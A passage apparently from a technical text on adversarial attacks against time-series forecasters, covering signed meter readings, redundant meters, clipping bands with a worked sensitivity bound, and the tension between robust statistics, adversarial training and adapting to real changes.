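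The test must also match the attacker's access to the data. On traffic data, Su and colleagues found that most gradient attacks raised the squared error of the network TimesNet by 60% to 105% when they could give the same moment different false values in different input windows. When each moment had to have the same false value in every window, their best attack raised the error by 15%. The larger increases are relevant if someone can alter the data each time the forecaster requests it, and the smaller one if someone can alter the stored record once.

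### Securing the data source

Data authentication stops some attacks that no estimator could detect. A meter can digitally sign each reading using the value, the time and a secret key. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered reading, even if the change is only 0.1, which statistical tests often miss. Signed times and sequence numbers also expose replayed or missing readings. If every forecast has to use the same signed record, an attacker cannot give different windows different values for the same moment.

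A signature proves where a reading came from, but the reading can still be wrong, because a meter that is broken or controlled by an attacker signs its false readings too. Signatures also do not help when the attacker changes the quantity being measured. In the study by Miermont and colleagues, the attacker generated real traffic on a mobile network, which a properly working meter would record and sign correctly.

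Independent meters can help with compromised devices. If three meters measure the same quantity and an attacker controls one, their median always lies between the two honest readings. Giving each meter its own key prevents the attacker from altering the other two readings in transit. The attacker can then corrupt only a minority of the values at each moment, as classical robust statistics requires.

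### Combining the two kinds of defence

Clipping and limits on sensitivity work together when the clipping band does not depend on readings that an attacker can change. Suppose that a filter clips each reading to within $ks$ of a trusted reference value, where $s$ is a fixed scale, and a linear forecaster then applies weights $w_i$. Let $M$ be a set of readings that may take any value, while every other reading may change by up to $e$. The forecast moves by at most

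$$e\sum_{i\notin M}|w_i| + 2ks\sum_{i\in M}|w_i| .$$

For exponential smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$, $k=2$, $s=1$ and $e=0.1$, an outlier in the latest reading and small changes to all the others together move the forecast by at most 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88. Without clipping, an outlier of 60 in the latest reading would alone move it by 12. If the clipping band follows recent forecasts instead of staying fixed, the limit no longer holds, because an attacker can move the band a little at each step.

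The two defences conflict in training. Robust statistics gives less weight to examples with very large errors, while adversarial training with squared error gives them more. If an example has residual $r$, its worst-case loss is

$$\big(|r|+e\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|\big)^2 = r^2 + 2|r|\,e\sum_i|w_i| + \big(e\sum_i|w_i|\big)^2 ,$$

so the attack adds most to the loss of examples that were already far off, including outliers. With absolute error, the attack adds the same $e\sum_i|w_i|$ to every example, and bad targets gain no extra influence. Wild readings among the inputs can still distort the fit, so the modeller should clean the history before starting adversarial training.

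They also conflict with the need to follow real changes. A trusted reference based on past weeks protects the forecast from an attacker who shifts the readings gradually, but when the workshop installs a new machine, the filter clips correct readings until someone updates the reference. Giving recent readings less weight reduces the damage from an attack on them, but it also slows the forecast's response to the new machine.
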